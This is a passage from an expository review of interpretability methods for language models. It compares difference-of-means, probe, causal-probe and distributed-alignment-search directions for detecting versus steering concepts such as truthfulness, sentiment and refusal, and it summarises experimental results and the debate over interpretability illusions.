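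They trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. On Alice's questions, the correct answer and the answer the model will give are nearly always the same, as on the ally trials. The table shows how much of the gap between two AUROCs each probe recovered. 0% is the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's answers, and 100% is the AUROC of a truth probe on Alice's hard questions. All three methods use one activation per question.

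| Method | Addition | Subtraction | Implication between sentences | Average over datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 87% | 68% | 65% | 69% |
| Logistic regression | 74% | 51% | 83% | 68% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 73% | 35% | 78% | 60% |

The first version of the paper tested only addition, and the difference of means transferred best on that task. Across all the datasets, it was only slightly ahead of logistic regression. When the probes used both activations of a contrast pair, logistic regression was slightly ahead, at 75% against 72%. CCS recovered 54%, but only 15% when it was trained on all the questions, including Bob's.

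The difference of means did worse than the other two methods on questions like those it was trained on, so its success on new ones needs explaining. Logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis can give a large weight to any small feature that happens to separate the easy questions, even though that feature may be absent from hard ones. The difference of means has no weights to tune in this way. Mallen and colleagues also point out that it always has a positive inner product with any direction that scores true statements higher on average, so it can't be perpendicular to the truth direction or point the opposite way. Their results only partly fit this account, because the difference of means had an advantage in moving from easy questions to hard ones but not from Alice to Bob. The penalty for logistic regression was also fixed in advance, and tuning it might have narrowed the gap.

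The layer also mattered. When tested on Bob's questions, probes trained on Alice's usually tracked the truth in the middle layers but sometimes tracked the model's answer in later ones. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer that came within 5% of the best performance above chance on Alice's questions. Jayabahu similarly found that probes trained on ally trials read the true bit correctly at earlier layers and reversed it at later ones.

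A positive inner product can also be very small. The difference of means includes everything that differs between the two averages, in proportion to the size of each difference, so a large confound can outweigh the concept. When a confound is only partial, the difference of means also can't use the exceptions, unlike the discriminant direction, which could do so with the long and short statements.

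## Is the direction that best detects a concept the one that best changes it?

The best direction for detecting a concept can differ from the best direction for changing it, even with unlimited data and no confound. A detector only has to score positive examples above negative ones, and it can use anything in the activations that helps. Steering adds a vector to the activations, and the rest of the model responds to everything that vector contains.

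### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists faced this problem before language models existed. Some record brain activity to work out what a paralysed patient wants to communicate, and others to tell a surgeon where it is safe to cut. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014) point out that the first group needs a filter, a list of weights that extracts the signal from the recordings, while the second needs a pattern, a list of how strongly the signal appears in each channel.

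Suppose one electrode records the signal plus the patient's heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second recording from the first leaves the signal, so the best filter is (1, −1). The signal appears only at the first electrode, so the pattern is (1, 0). A surgeon who used the filter to locate the signal would wrongly think both places mattered equally. In another of their examples, the best classifier gives twice as much weight to a channel with no information about the classes as to the informative one.

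The discriminant direction is a filter. In the two-dimensional example from earlier, it was (1, −0.9), because subtracting most of the second coordinate cancels random variation in the first. Haufe and colleagues prove that multiplying a filter by the covariance of the data gives the matching pattern, up to scale. Within each class, both variances are 1 and the correlation is 0.9, so the product is

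(1 − 0.9 × 0.9, 0.9 − 0.9) = (0.19, 0)

which is a multiple of Δμ = (1, 0). (Their formula uses the covariance of both classes pooled together. With equal classes, that gives (0.44, 0), the same direction.) The result holds for any covariance that has an inverse. The discriminant is Σ⁻¹Δμ, and multiplying it by Σ returns Δμ. The difference of means is the pattern that belongs to the discriminant filter.

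Steering along the filter pushes activations to unusual values. A push of length 1 along (1, −0.9) raises the first coordinate by 0.74 and lowers the second by 0.67, although in real data the two rise and fall together. The within-class standard deviation along the filter is 0.32, so this push covers about three standard deviations, while a push of the same length along Δμ covers one.

A pattern only describes how activations vary with the concept in the data, not which part of that variation the model uses.

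### A guarantee for the difference of means

The best push depends on how the later layers read out the concept. Suppose they compute a weighted sum β · h. A push of length 1 along a direction u changes that sum by β · u, which is largest when u points the same way as β. So if β pointed along the discriminant, the discriminant would also be the best steering direction. Researchers usually don't know β, so the table shows the effect of each push in the two-dimensional example for three possible readouts, all of which separate the classes better than chance.

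| The model's readout, β | Push along the difference of means | Push along the discriminant |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| (1, −0.9) | 1.00 | 1.35 |
| (1, 2) | 1.00 | −0.59 |

A push along the discriminant works better for one readout but moves another the wrong way. In 2023 Nora Belrose showed, in a post for the research group EleutherAI, that the difference of means, Δμ, is the best choice in the worst case. If β · Δμ is zero or negative, the readout's average score is no higher for positive examples than for negative ones, and for the usual loss functions a constant guess does at least as well as the readout. So any readout that beats a constant guess has β · Δμ above zero, and a push along Δμ moves it the right way. For every other direction, there is some readout that beats a constant guess but that a push moves the wrong way.

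The argument assumes a concept with two values, a linear readout and an added vector of fixed length. It still holds when some labels are wrong, and even when the model uses a somewhat different concept from the researcher's, as long as the model's readout predicts the researcher's labels better than a constant guess does. It also assumes that the class averages are known exactly, which is never true in practice.

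The guarantee covers only the sign of the effect. A readout of (0.01, 1) also qualifies, and a push of length 1 along Δμ would change it by 0.01. In the worst case, pushing along the difference of means has almost no effect, while pushing along other directions has the opposite of the intended effect. A researcher who has good evidence about β can choose a better direction.

### Early comparisons

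In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tried to make a model more truthful by shifting the outputs of selected attention heads, the parallel units that bring in information from other tokens. They considered two directions for the shift, the weights of a trained probe and the difference between the averages for true and false statements. Marks and Tegmark made a similar comparison and found that the two methods were about equally accurate as detectors, but the difference of averages had more influence on the model's output.

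Marks and Tegmark's explanation of the difference is similar to the heartbeat example. Activations vary along the truth direction and along a second direction that is unrelated to truth but not perpendicular to the truth direction. Logistic regression tilts its weights away from the second direction to reduce interference. This improves the detector, but the weights no longer point along the truth direction.

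Mallen and colleagues tested their probes on the "quirky" models by reflecting activations across the average along each probe's direction. The difference of means again affected the output most, but its effect was fairly small in the middle layers, where it had transferred best as a detector.

These experiments compared separate directions, each at a chosen strength. A direction can win such a comparison just by disturbing the model more.

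### Steering with a fixed side effect

Sadeghi and Becker designed their November 2026 experiments to avoid this problem. They measured detection and steering along the λ family, which runs from the covariance-corrected direction to the difference of means, at 13 values of λ and at the difference of means itself. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, at a layer a little under halfway through each model. They estimated truthfulness directions from answers to 408 TruthfulQA questions and tested them on the other 409. For sentiment, they used 2,000 Yelp reviews, half of them for estimation.

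They measured steering towards truth by how much it raised the log-probability of the true answer relative to the most probable false one. For sentiment, they gave the model the start of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and compared the probabilities of eight positive words, such as "great", with those of eight negative ones.

To measure the side effect, they ran the same intervention on 200 unrelated Wikipedia sentences and calculated how much the model's next-word predictions changed. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. They tried each direction at six strengths and interpolated to find its effect at the same small level of side effect. A direction that disturbed unrelated text less could therefore be applied more strongly.

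They also fixed their hypotheses and decision rules before running the experiments. The main hypothesis was that the best direction for steering would be closer to the difference of means than the best direction for detection. To test it, they compared the sets of λ values that came within one standard error of the best result. The second was that some intermediate direction would steer at least 10% better than the difference of means. They chose that direction on one held-out set and measured its gain on another.

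The table gives the results, with λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance. The last three columns show steering effects as multiples of the effect of the difference of means.

| Concept and model | Best λ for detection | Best λ for steering | Effect at λ = τ | Chosen intermediate direction | The same, with matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | τ to 3τ | 316τ | 0.21 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
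| Truthfulness, Qwen | τ | 100τ to 316τ | 0.25 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.3τ to τ | 32τ | 0.64 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 3τ | 32τ | 0.76 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 3τ | 32τ | 0.79 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | τ | 10τ to 32τ | 1.00 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

The main hypothesis held in all six cases. Detection peaked near λ = τ, and steering peaked much closer to the difference of means. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ was a far better detector than the difference of means but had only 21% to 64% of its steering effect.

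The second hypothesis failed for truthfulness, where the largest gain was 9.6%, just under the threshold. For sentiment it held in all three models, with gains of 27% to 56%. But the sentiment directions came from the first 120 words of each review, while the steering prompts contained only the first 24 words and the closing phrase. When Sadeghi and Becker computed the directions from the steering prompts instead, the gain disappeared in Llama and Gemma and fell to 31% in Qwen. Much of the apparent advantage of intermediate directions for sentiment therefore came from the mismatch between the two sets of text.

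The matched texts also produced an odd result for truthfulness in Gemma, where an intermediate direction was 87% better than the difference of means. The effect of the difference of means had fallen from 0.56 to 0.19 after the researchers removed an instruction from the prompt, while the intermediate direction's effect had not grown. The main hypothesis still held in all six cases.

They then repeated the experiment at ten depths, using fewer values of λ, for a total of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The main hypothesis held in 59. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the difference of means had almost no steering effect. Neighbouring layers of one model are similar, so this is weaker evidence than 59 independent confirmations, but it rules out a lucky choice of layer. The result also held for budgets from a quarter to four times the original. In the four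 cases where rotation could reach the budget, it held when they rotated activations towards a direction instead of adding the direction to them.

A simple calculation explains most of the pattern. Suppose a push affects the behaviour only through its component along Δμ. Then the effect of pushing along another direction, relative to pushing along Δμ, is the cosine between the two directions multiplied by how much larger a push the budget allows. Directions at the detection end had cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 with Δμ, and the pushes allowed along them were 1.3 to 1.5 times as large, which is too little to compensate. Across the whole family, the predicted effects correlated with the measured effects at 0.91 to 1.00. The predictions were too low for sentiment and in Gemma, so the component perpendicular to Δμ sometimes helps as well.

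The difference between the two directions was less clear for a third concept, "unknown", which Sadeghi and Becker used to steer the models towards answering "I don't know" to factual questions. Among wrong answers that a model rarely repeated when asked again, steering with the difference of means raised the share of "I don't know" replies by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. The best detector raised it by 32, 28 and 18 points, so it was clearly worse only in Llama. For this concept, the detector's λ was as high as 32τ in some runs, which put its direction close to the difference of means.

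Filters and patterns also have to be transferred between models differently. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between pairs of models on neutral text. A steering vector is a change in the activations, so the map from the first model to the second can be applied to it directly. A probe has to give corresponding activations the same score, so it needs the transpose of the map from the second model to the first. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the second model's own probe. The transferred difference of means kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect, a smaller share than the probe kept in 11 of the 12 comparisons. Under rules fixed in advance, nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive, and some of the loss may come from the maps, which fitted the concept texts poorly.

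For truthfulness and sentiment, the experiments measured changes in the model's probabilities rather than how often its answer changed. The budget covered only unrelated text for all three concepts. Within those limits, the experiments are the most careful comparison so far, and they support using the difference of means, or a direction near it, as the default for steering.

### Directions with little variance

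A filter departs from the pattern for a good reason when it cancels real variation. A probe can also depart from it because of directions in which the activations hardly vary at all. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show how this happens in linear regression. If we describe the activations by their principal components, the weight on each component is

w = c / (s² + λ/n)

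where c is the component's covariance with the target, s² is its variance, λ is the penalty and n is the number of examples. Take 8,000 examples and a target with variance 1. A component with no real relation to the target will still have a sample covariance of about s/√8,000. Without a penalty, its weight is typically 0.011 if s = 1 but 1.1 if s = 0.01. Setting λ/n to 0.01 reduces the second weight to about 0.011 and leaves the first almost unchanged.

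One experiment compared directions for birth year in Llama-2-7B, using data on 8,000 people. At the end of a person's name, an interchange intervention replaced the component along a direction with the component from someone born in another decade, to test whether the model's answer would move to that decade. The unpenalised probe predicted birth years with the lowest error on the data used to fit it, but intervening along its direction left a squared error of 13.7 in the model's answers, the same as doing nothing. With a suitable penalty, the probe predicted birth years less accurately, but the error after the intervention fell to 7.1. A direction trained on its causal effect reduced the error to 6.4.

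Sampling noise isn't the only cause of this failure. Emneby and colleagues also found it in a small transformer where no sampling was needed, because they could list every possible input. Some components had a small but real covariance with the target, but the model barely used them.

An intermediate penalty again gave the best intervention. A very large penalty did worse, although it leads to the regression counterpart of the difference of means. The researchers chose the best penalty by its intervention results on the same data they report, so 7.1 is probably a little optimistic.

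### Causal probes

Researchers can restrict a probe to directions that affect the model's output instead of relying on a penalty. Shafran and Geva did this with "causal probes" in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (October 2026). They start from an approximation for small pushes, in which the change in a concept's expression is the product of three factors. Capacity is how much the push changes the output. Responsiveness is how much room the current text leaves for the concept to become more or less likely. Alignment is how much the change in output favours words that express the concept.

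They measured these factors for 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Capacity was concentrated in the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions out of several thousand, and the difference of means had 26% more capacity than ordinary linear probes. To build a causal probe, they averaged the model's sensitivity over many texts, kept the 128 directions with the greatest effect on the output, and trained a linear probe on only those.

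They then steered each model with each kind of direction and had a language model grade the text on both fluency and how well it expressed the concept. Causal probes improved the median score over ordinary probes by 118% in Gemma, 57% in Qwen, 23% in Mistral and 17% in Llama, but their median detection accuracy was lower, at 90.4% compared with 93.8%. So an ordinary probe gets its last few points of accuracy from directions that have little effect on the later layers.

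Causal probes often steered only about as well as the difference of means, which takes much less compute. They are mainly better for someone who wants one direction that both detects and changes a concept.

Shafran and Geva also found that the most effective direction for a concept depends on the text. The directions they computed for different texts usually had cosine similarities below 0.2, and a fixed direction poorly aligned with the most effective one for a text could suppress the concept it was meant to promote. Any single steering direction, including the difference of means, is therefore a compromise between texts.

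### When the difference of means is not the answer

Detection and steering results diverged in a different way in *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B contradictory instructions. For example, a system prompt, which holds the developer's instructions, might ask for JSON (a data format) while the user asked for plain text. The researchers looked for directions that predict which instruction the model will obey. The covariance-corrected difference of means was right 97% of the time, averaged over the two outcomes, compared with 92% for logistic regression and 81% for the plain difference of means. A classifier given only the type of conflict and the wording style was right 80% of the time, so the plain difference of means captured little beyond those two features.

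For steering, they used four kinds of conflict and counted the share of coherent replies that followed the system prompt.

| Direction added | Share following the system prompt |
|---|---|
| None | 0.132 |
| Covariance-corrected difference of means | 0.156 |
| One of four separate logistic regression probes | 0.11 to 0.26 |
| Average of the four probes | 0.530 |

The best detector barely changed the model's behaviour. This fits the earlier results, because the researchers added only λ = 10⁻⁶ to the variances. Sadeghi and Becker measured an average variance, τ, of about 0.01 in the same model two layers later. If the activations here were similar, λ was about a ten-thousandth of τ, far below the level at which detection directions had already become poor for steering.

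The averaged probes' success is harder to explain if class averages are generally better for steering, since each of the four probes came from a trained classifier. Perhaps each probe mixes something common to all four conflicts with details of its own, and averaging keeps the common part while the details partly cancel. The average's advantage in the table is somewhat inflated because the separate probes ran at a lower strength. At that strength the average reached 0.395, still well above any of them. Balp-Straffon and colleagues never steered with the plain difference of means, so their result doesn't show that the averaged probes are better than it. The evidence also comes from one model, and some counted successes were flawed. For example, the automatic check accepted future-tense replies as present tense.

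In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B about real things and invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". The difference of means between the two sets of activations separated them perfectly (AUROC 1.000). The researchers hoped that adding this difference to the model's activations would make it refuse to answer questions about things that don't exist. Instead, the model refused less often and made up more answers.

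The contrast data help explain this. The two sets differed in whether the subject was real, but the researchers wanted to change whether the model refused. They built a separate refusal direction from the model's output weights for words such as "cannot". Its cosine with the difference of means was −0.06, so invented subjects score slightly lower on the refusal direction than real ones, on average. On this measure, the readout for refusal does worse than a constant guess at telling invented subjects from real ones, so Belrose's guarantee doesn't apply. Contrasting refusals with answers might have given a more useful difference of means, but the researchers didn't test this.

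They had more success when they took a second detection direction, built from output words such as "Unfortunately", and rotated it 15 degrees towards the refusal direction. Refusals rose from 40% to 73% on questions about obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% on questions with subtler inventions, though each group had only 30 questions. There was one new error on 55 real questions.

In other cases, no available direction works. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes seven ways of choosing a direction to help a model answer correctly more often, including using a probe's weights and the difference of means between successful and unsuccessful attempts. All seven changed the model's output, but none consistently improved its success on held-out questions. A model's activations can show that an answer is likely to be wrong without containing anything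 that would correct it.

A single direction can also both detect a behaviour and change it. Gemma 2 2B normally wraps JSON in formatting marks, and Galeone and colleagues found a direction in its output weights that detected this behaviour and, when added, stopped it in every test. None of 100 random directions had any effect. Yet a difference of means for the same behaviour was nearly perpendicular to the direction that worked. The angle between separately built detection and steering directions also did not predict whether a behaviour could be steered, although the researchers had hoped it would. It was close to 90 degrees for both the JSON formatting, which was easy to change, and hallucination, which was not.

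## Does training a method on its own causal effect solve the problem?

Researchers usually compute a direction from activations, then test whether intervening along it changes the model's behaviour. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead intervenes during training and keeps whichever direction produces the desired output.

### How distributed alignment search works

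DAS needs pairs of inputs that call for different outputs. For example, "The author near the senators" should continue with "is", and "The authors near the senators" with "are". The researcher picks a layer and a token, keeps the model's weights fixed and starts from a random direction v. Training then repeats four steps:

1. Run the model on one sentence of a pair, the base, and on the other, the source, and record both activations.
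2. Perform an interchange along v, which replaces the base's component along v with the source's and gives a new activation, h′.
3. Let the remaining layers compute from h′, and read off the probability p of the source's next word, here "are".
4. Calculate the cross-entropy loss, −log p, and adjust v slightly to lower it.

The loss is 0.69 when p is 0.5, 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 0.01 when p is 0.99. It reaches zero only when p is 1, so a larger effect always lowers the loss, though only slightly once p is close to 1. DAS can also train several perpendicular directions at once and swap the subspace they span. Researchers often score the result by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs on which the model gives the intended output after the swap.

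DAS searches every direction, including the difference of means, and optimises the effect on the model's output rather than how well the direction separates two classes. This seems to address the gap between detecting and steering, but the model may not use the resulting direction to represent the concept, because the loss measures only the change in output.

### The CausalGym comparison

In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) compared DAS with six other ways of choosing a direction. They built 29 grammar tasks from pairs like the one about the authors and the senators, with 400 training pairs and 100 separate test pairs per task. They tested nine models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same data. For each method, they measured the effect at every part of the sentence in each layer, kept the largest effect in each layer,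 and averaged these over the layers.

The score for an interchange was the natural logarithm of the factor by which it changed the odds between the two possible next words. If "is" is four times as likely as "are" before the interchange and a quarter as likely afterwards, the odds have changed by a factor of 16, and the score is ln 16, or about 2.8.

A method trained on the output might succeed even when there is nothing to find, so the study also included control tasks. These kept the same sentences but replaced the two correct next words with "dog" and "give". A method's selectivity at each site is its effect on the real task minus its effect on the control task. The table shows the averages for the largest model.

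| Method | Effect | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference of means | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| k-means | 1.87 | 1.54 |
| Principal component analysis | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Random direction | 0.01 | 0.02 |

An effect of 9.95 means the odds changed by a factor of about 21,000, compared with about 31 for the probe. Linear discriminant analysis, which had far fewer examples than dimensions, did little better than a random direction. After the correction, DAS fell behind both the probe and the difference of means. It was the most selective method only in the three smallest models, and in two of those its lead over the probe was slight. Arora and colleagues concluded that access to the model's outputs during training accounts for much of DAS's advantage. They also found effects with DAS in a model that had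 not yet been trained.

Control tasks correct a method's score for a whole task, but they can't show whether the model itself produces the effect at a particular place. CausalGym's comparison with whole-state patching can. Whole-state patching requires no training and copies the entire activation from the source run, so it transfers everything the model computed there. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) point out in *Whose Effect Is It?* that DAS's published scores are typically two to three times those of whole-state patching, in models of every size, although one might expect whole-state patching to set an upper limit because any direction is only part of the activation. After the correction for control tasks, DAS was no more selective than whole-state patching on the typical task in any model above 31 million parameters.

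Tanyel and Ayvaz also found a bug in CausalGym's released code, which swaps the token positions of the base and the source. This doesn't matter when the two sentences have the same number of tokens up to the relevant point, but on 19 of the 29 tasks it made some interventions read the wrong token. They fixed the bug and re-ran those tasks on the five smallest models. The effect of the difference of means rose from 58–78% of the whole-state effect to 96–98%, and that of the probes reached 96–100%. DAS still had a larger effect than every other method on all 19 tasks, at 1.9 to 3.7 times the whole-state effect. They did not re-run the largest model, so the table probably understates the effects of the probe and the difference of means.

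### How a part can exceed the whole

Write Δ for the difference between the source's activation and the base's. Suppose that, for small changes, the later layers respond through a weighted sum with weights β. Copying the whole activation then changes the output by β · Δ. An interchange along v copies only the part (v · Δ) v, so its effect is

(β · v)(v · Δ)

If we split Δ along a full set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to β · Δ. A single direction can therefore have a larger effect than all of Δ only if the other directions together move the output the opposite way.

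Suppose Δ = (5, 0) and β = (1, 1), so switching the input changes only the first coordinate, but the later layers read both.

| What the interchange copies | Change in the activation | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | (5, 0) | 5 |
| The part along (1, 0) | (5, 0) | 5 |
| The part along (0.8, 0.6) | (3.2, 2.4) | 5.6 |
| The part along (0.6, −0.8) | (1.8, −2.4) | −0.6 |

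Interchanging the direction (0.8, 0.6) has a larger effect than interchanging the whole activation because it changes the second coordinate by 2.4, although the two inputs don't differ there. Interchanging the perpendicular direction as well would undo that change. So the extra 0.6 isn't evidence that (0.8, 0.6) isolates the concept better than (1, 0), the only direction in which the two activations differ.

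The largest effect comes from the direction halfway between Δ and β. As a multiple of the whole-state effect, it is

½ (1 + 1/cos θ)

where θ is the angle between Δ and β. In the example θ is 45 degrees, so the largest effect is 1.21 times the whole-state effect, or 6.04. When Tanyel and Ayvaz measured the angle in real models, just before the output, its median was 79.7 degrees, which gives a factor of 3.3.

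The formula also explains why the difference of means doesn't have this problem. If every pair changes the activation along the same line, the difference of means points along Δ, and an interchange along it has the same effect as copying the whole activation. An interchange along β also has that effect. Only a mixture of the two directions can have a larger effect, and a loss that rewards ever larger effects favours such a mixture.

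### How often the excess appears

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this account on 90 tasks and 14 models ranging from 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They began with the last layer's activation at the last token. Only a final rescaling and the conversion to word scores come after this activation, so copying all of it has exactly the same effect as replacing the entire input. They call this effect T.

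Each task in each model counts as one case. In 1,124 cases, a separate search showed that some direction could exceed T on the test pairs. DAS with cross-entropy exceeded T in 1,096 of them, with a typical effect of 1.6 to 3.0 times T, depending on the model.

Twenty-seven of the 28 exceptions came from sentences where the base's next word, "ever", was already very unlikely. Making an improbable word even less probable barely improves the cross-entropy loss, so training stopped short of the largest possible effect.

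They then changed only the loss, training DAS from the same random directions to minimise the squared difference between its effect and T. The typical result was within 3% of T. Since the model, the pairs and the set of possible directions were unchanged, the excess came from the original training objective. The objective determines how large an effect DAS produces, within the limits set by the model.

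A confound in CausalGym's number-agreement tasks does not seem to explain why DAS exceeds T. In these tasks, the source can have a different noun as well as a different number, such as "senators" for "minister". If the change of noun worked against the change of number, whole-state patching would have a weaker effect, and DAS could exceed it by isolating number. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this with pairs in which only the number changed. DAS still exceeded T in all 84 cases, by about as much as before, and changing only the noun had no effect on average.

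Testing on held-out pairs didn't remove the excess either. DAS was above T in all 13 cases of one task with new sentence templates, and in 223 of 224 cases with new prompts about facts such as the language of a city. Testing on held-out pairs reveals when a direction has memorised particular names or cities, but the extra push can be the same for every example and so carry over to new ones. When the test sentences had a different grammatical construction or template, the excess often disappeared, but in those cases no direction could exceed T. The result of a held-out test therefore depends on how different the new pairs are.

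Fabien Roger reported a related problem with a gender direction he trained by gradient descent. He later noted that it did worse on augmented data than the difference of means, a simple subtraction that doesn't use the training objective. This result covers only one concept.

### Effects inside the network

At earlier layers, copying one token's activation usually has only part of the effect T, because the model can still use the other tokens from the base sentence. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore measured the whole-state effect separately at each site (one part of the sentence at one layer). In six models with up to a billion parameters, DAS had a significantly larger effect than the whole state at 16,489 of the 18,221 sites that changing the input could change.

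Whole-state patching at a single site can underestimate what the model does there, for instance if a second site has to change too. To allow for this, the researchers also measured how much each site added when they copied another part of the same layer along with it, and used the larger of the two figures as the reference. DAS still exceeded this stricter reference at 15,998 sites.

At 4,300 sites, DAS changed the output although whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, even with the stricter reference. Most of these DAS effects were small (the median was 4% of T), but a map of them would still suggest that the model uses those sites.

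Attention explains much of the excess inside the network. How strongly the last token attends to an earlier one depends partly on the earlier token's activation. Changing that activation along a learned direction can strengthen the connection even when copying the whole activation leaves it weak. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held all later attention weights at their base-run values, DAS's total excess fell by 58%, while the total effect of copying the whole activation fell by 10%.

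DAS generally exceeded the whole-state effect at a site when trained to match T, but came close to it when trained to match that effect instead. The difference of means also came close without any training on the output, with a total effect 0.88 times the whole-state total. The average gradient of the output, which plays the role of β, had a total effect 0.93 times the whole-state total. The direction halfway between these two directions reached 2.11 times. So a direction can have an excessive effect without any training if it mixes what the input changes with what the output depends on.

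These results change how to read CausalGym's ranking. Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt its measurements for the six models and found that, where DAS scored highest, copying the whole activation worked about as well as it did at the best location in the same layer. DAS therefore led because it had a larger effect than copying the whole activation at the same locations, not because it found better ones.

One task used sentences such as "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed", where "No" allows the next word to be "any". In the billion-parameter model, the whole-state effect moved from "No" to later words in later layers, as CausalGym describes. In layers 6 to 8, DAS still found an effect of 1.1 to 1.4 times T at "No", while whole-state patching found at most 0.06 times T. Holding attention fixed removed at least 97% of that DAS effect.

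Accuracy-based scores can hide the problem. Once whole-state patching gives the intended answer on every pair, DAS can't score higher, even if it pushes the probabilities further. A learned effect is easier to interpret when researchers also report the effect of patching the whole state at the same location.

When an effect is larger than that of replacing the whole state, its statistical uncertainty also needs checking. Tigges and colleagues reported that a DAS direction for sentiment had 109.8% of the effect of replacing the input. When Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the experiment with three random starts, they got 114.7%, with an interval from 85.0% to 137.4%. The interval includes 100%, so the apparent excess could be due to chance.

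### The subspace illusion

The comparison with whole-state patching is about the size of an effect. Researchers had earlier disputed whether DAS can find a route through the network that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that it can, and called the result an interpretability illusion.

They explained the idea with a tiny network that copies its input x. It first computes the activation (x, 0, x) and then produces the output

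0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The first number, h₁, varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second, h₂, could change the output but is always zero. Only h₃ both varies with the input and affects the output.

Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). An interchange along h₃ gives (1, 0, 5) and the correct output, 5. But an interchange along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The difference in h₁ between the two inputs has made h₂ nonzero, while h₃ still holds the base's value.

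Makelov and colleagues looked for the same thing in GPT-2 Small. They used unfinished sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and stop after words like "John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". They trained a DAS direction to carry the order of the two names, first inside an MLP layer that earlier research had found unimportant for this task, and then in the residual stream. The table shows how much each interchange reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of more than 100% reverses the preference on average.

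| What they copied | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that the next weights ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual-stream activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the next weights ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

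The MLP direction lost most of its effect when Makelov and colleagues removed a part that, like h₁ in the tiny network, can't influence the output by itself. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect, and after further tests they concluded that it was faithful to the model's computation. They did not reject DAS in general, but they expected such illusions to be common in MLP layers. In GPT-2 Small, at least three quarters of the MLP dimensions make no difference to the layer's output.

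### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of DAS, accepted in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the phenomenon exists but rejected the word "illusion". A concept's activations can vary partly along directions that don't affect the next weights' output, because nothing in training prevents it. A faithful direction may therefore contain a part that doesn't affect that output.

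They showed that testing a direction by removing the part the output ignores can reject the right answer. In the tiny network, the right answer is the direction h₃, which is (0, 0, 1), and the part of it that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). For the inputs 1 and 5, they calculated that an interchange using only that part gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would classify h₃ as an illusion.

Their calculation leaves the remaining vector at a length of about 0.45. If we rescale it to length 1, as an interchange along a direction normally requires, the output is 5 and the test accepts h₃. But the test then also accepts the supposed illusion, because both directions leave the same remainder, (0, 2, 1), after rescaling. With either version of the calculation, the test can't distinguish the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues had noted that the roles in the example are artificial,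 since rotating the coordinates can turn the illusory direction into the one that appears to carry the signal.

Wu and colleagues also questioned the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP direction changed only 4.2% of the answers, which they regarded as a null result. They pointed out that a model's preference can fall by half without changing its answer, as when a probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. But GPT-2's average preference was much stronger, at about 33 to 1, and a 46.7% reduction would bring it to roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argued that such a shift matters because several parts of a model often contribute to one answer.

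Wu and colleagues also objected to an experiment on factual recall in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. A direction trained this way may do no more than return the second fact's answer, and Wu and colleagues expected it to fail on other facts. They insisted on many training examples and separate test examples. This objection to the experiment is sound, but it doesn't affect the geometric argument.

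Copying the whole MLP activation didn't help change the answer at all, so GPT-2 doesn't normally produce the MLP direction's effect through that layer. The effect can be called an illusion if one is asking what the network does, or a discovery about its latent structure, as Wu and colleagues prefer, if one is asking what the network could be made to do.

The size of an effect doesn't always show whether a direction is faithful. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues judged faithful had an effect of 140.7%, which also exceeded the whole-state effect of 123.6%. In the tiny network, the disputed direction's effect exactly equaled the whole-state effect, so a check on size alone would have missed it.

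### Alignment with any algorithm

Ordinary DAS rotates the base's and the source's activations, replaces some of the base's rotated numbers with the source's, and then reverses the rotation to return to ordinary activation space. Researchers can make DAS more general by allowing any invertible function φ, called an alignment map, in place of the rotation. A non-linear φ could find concepts that don't lie along a direction.

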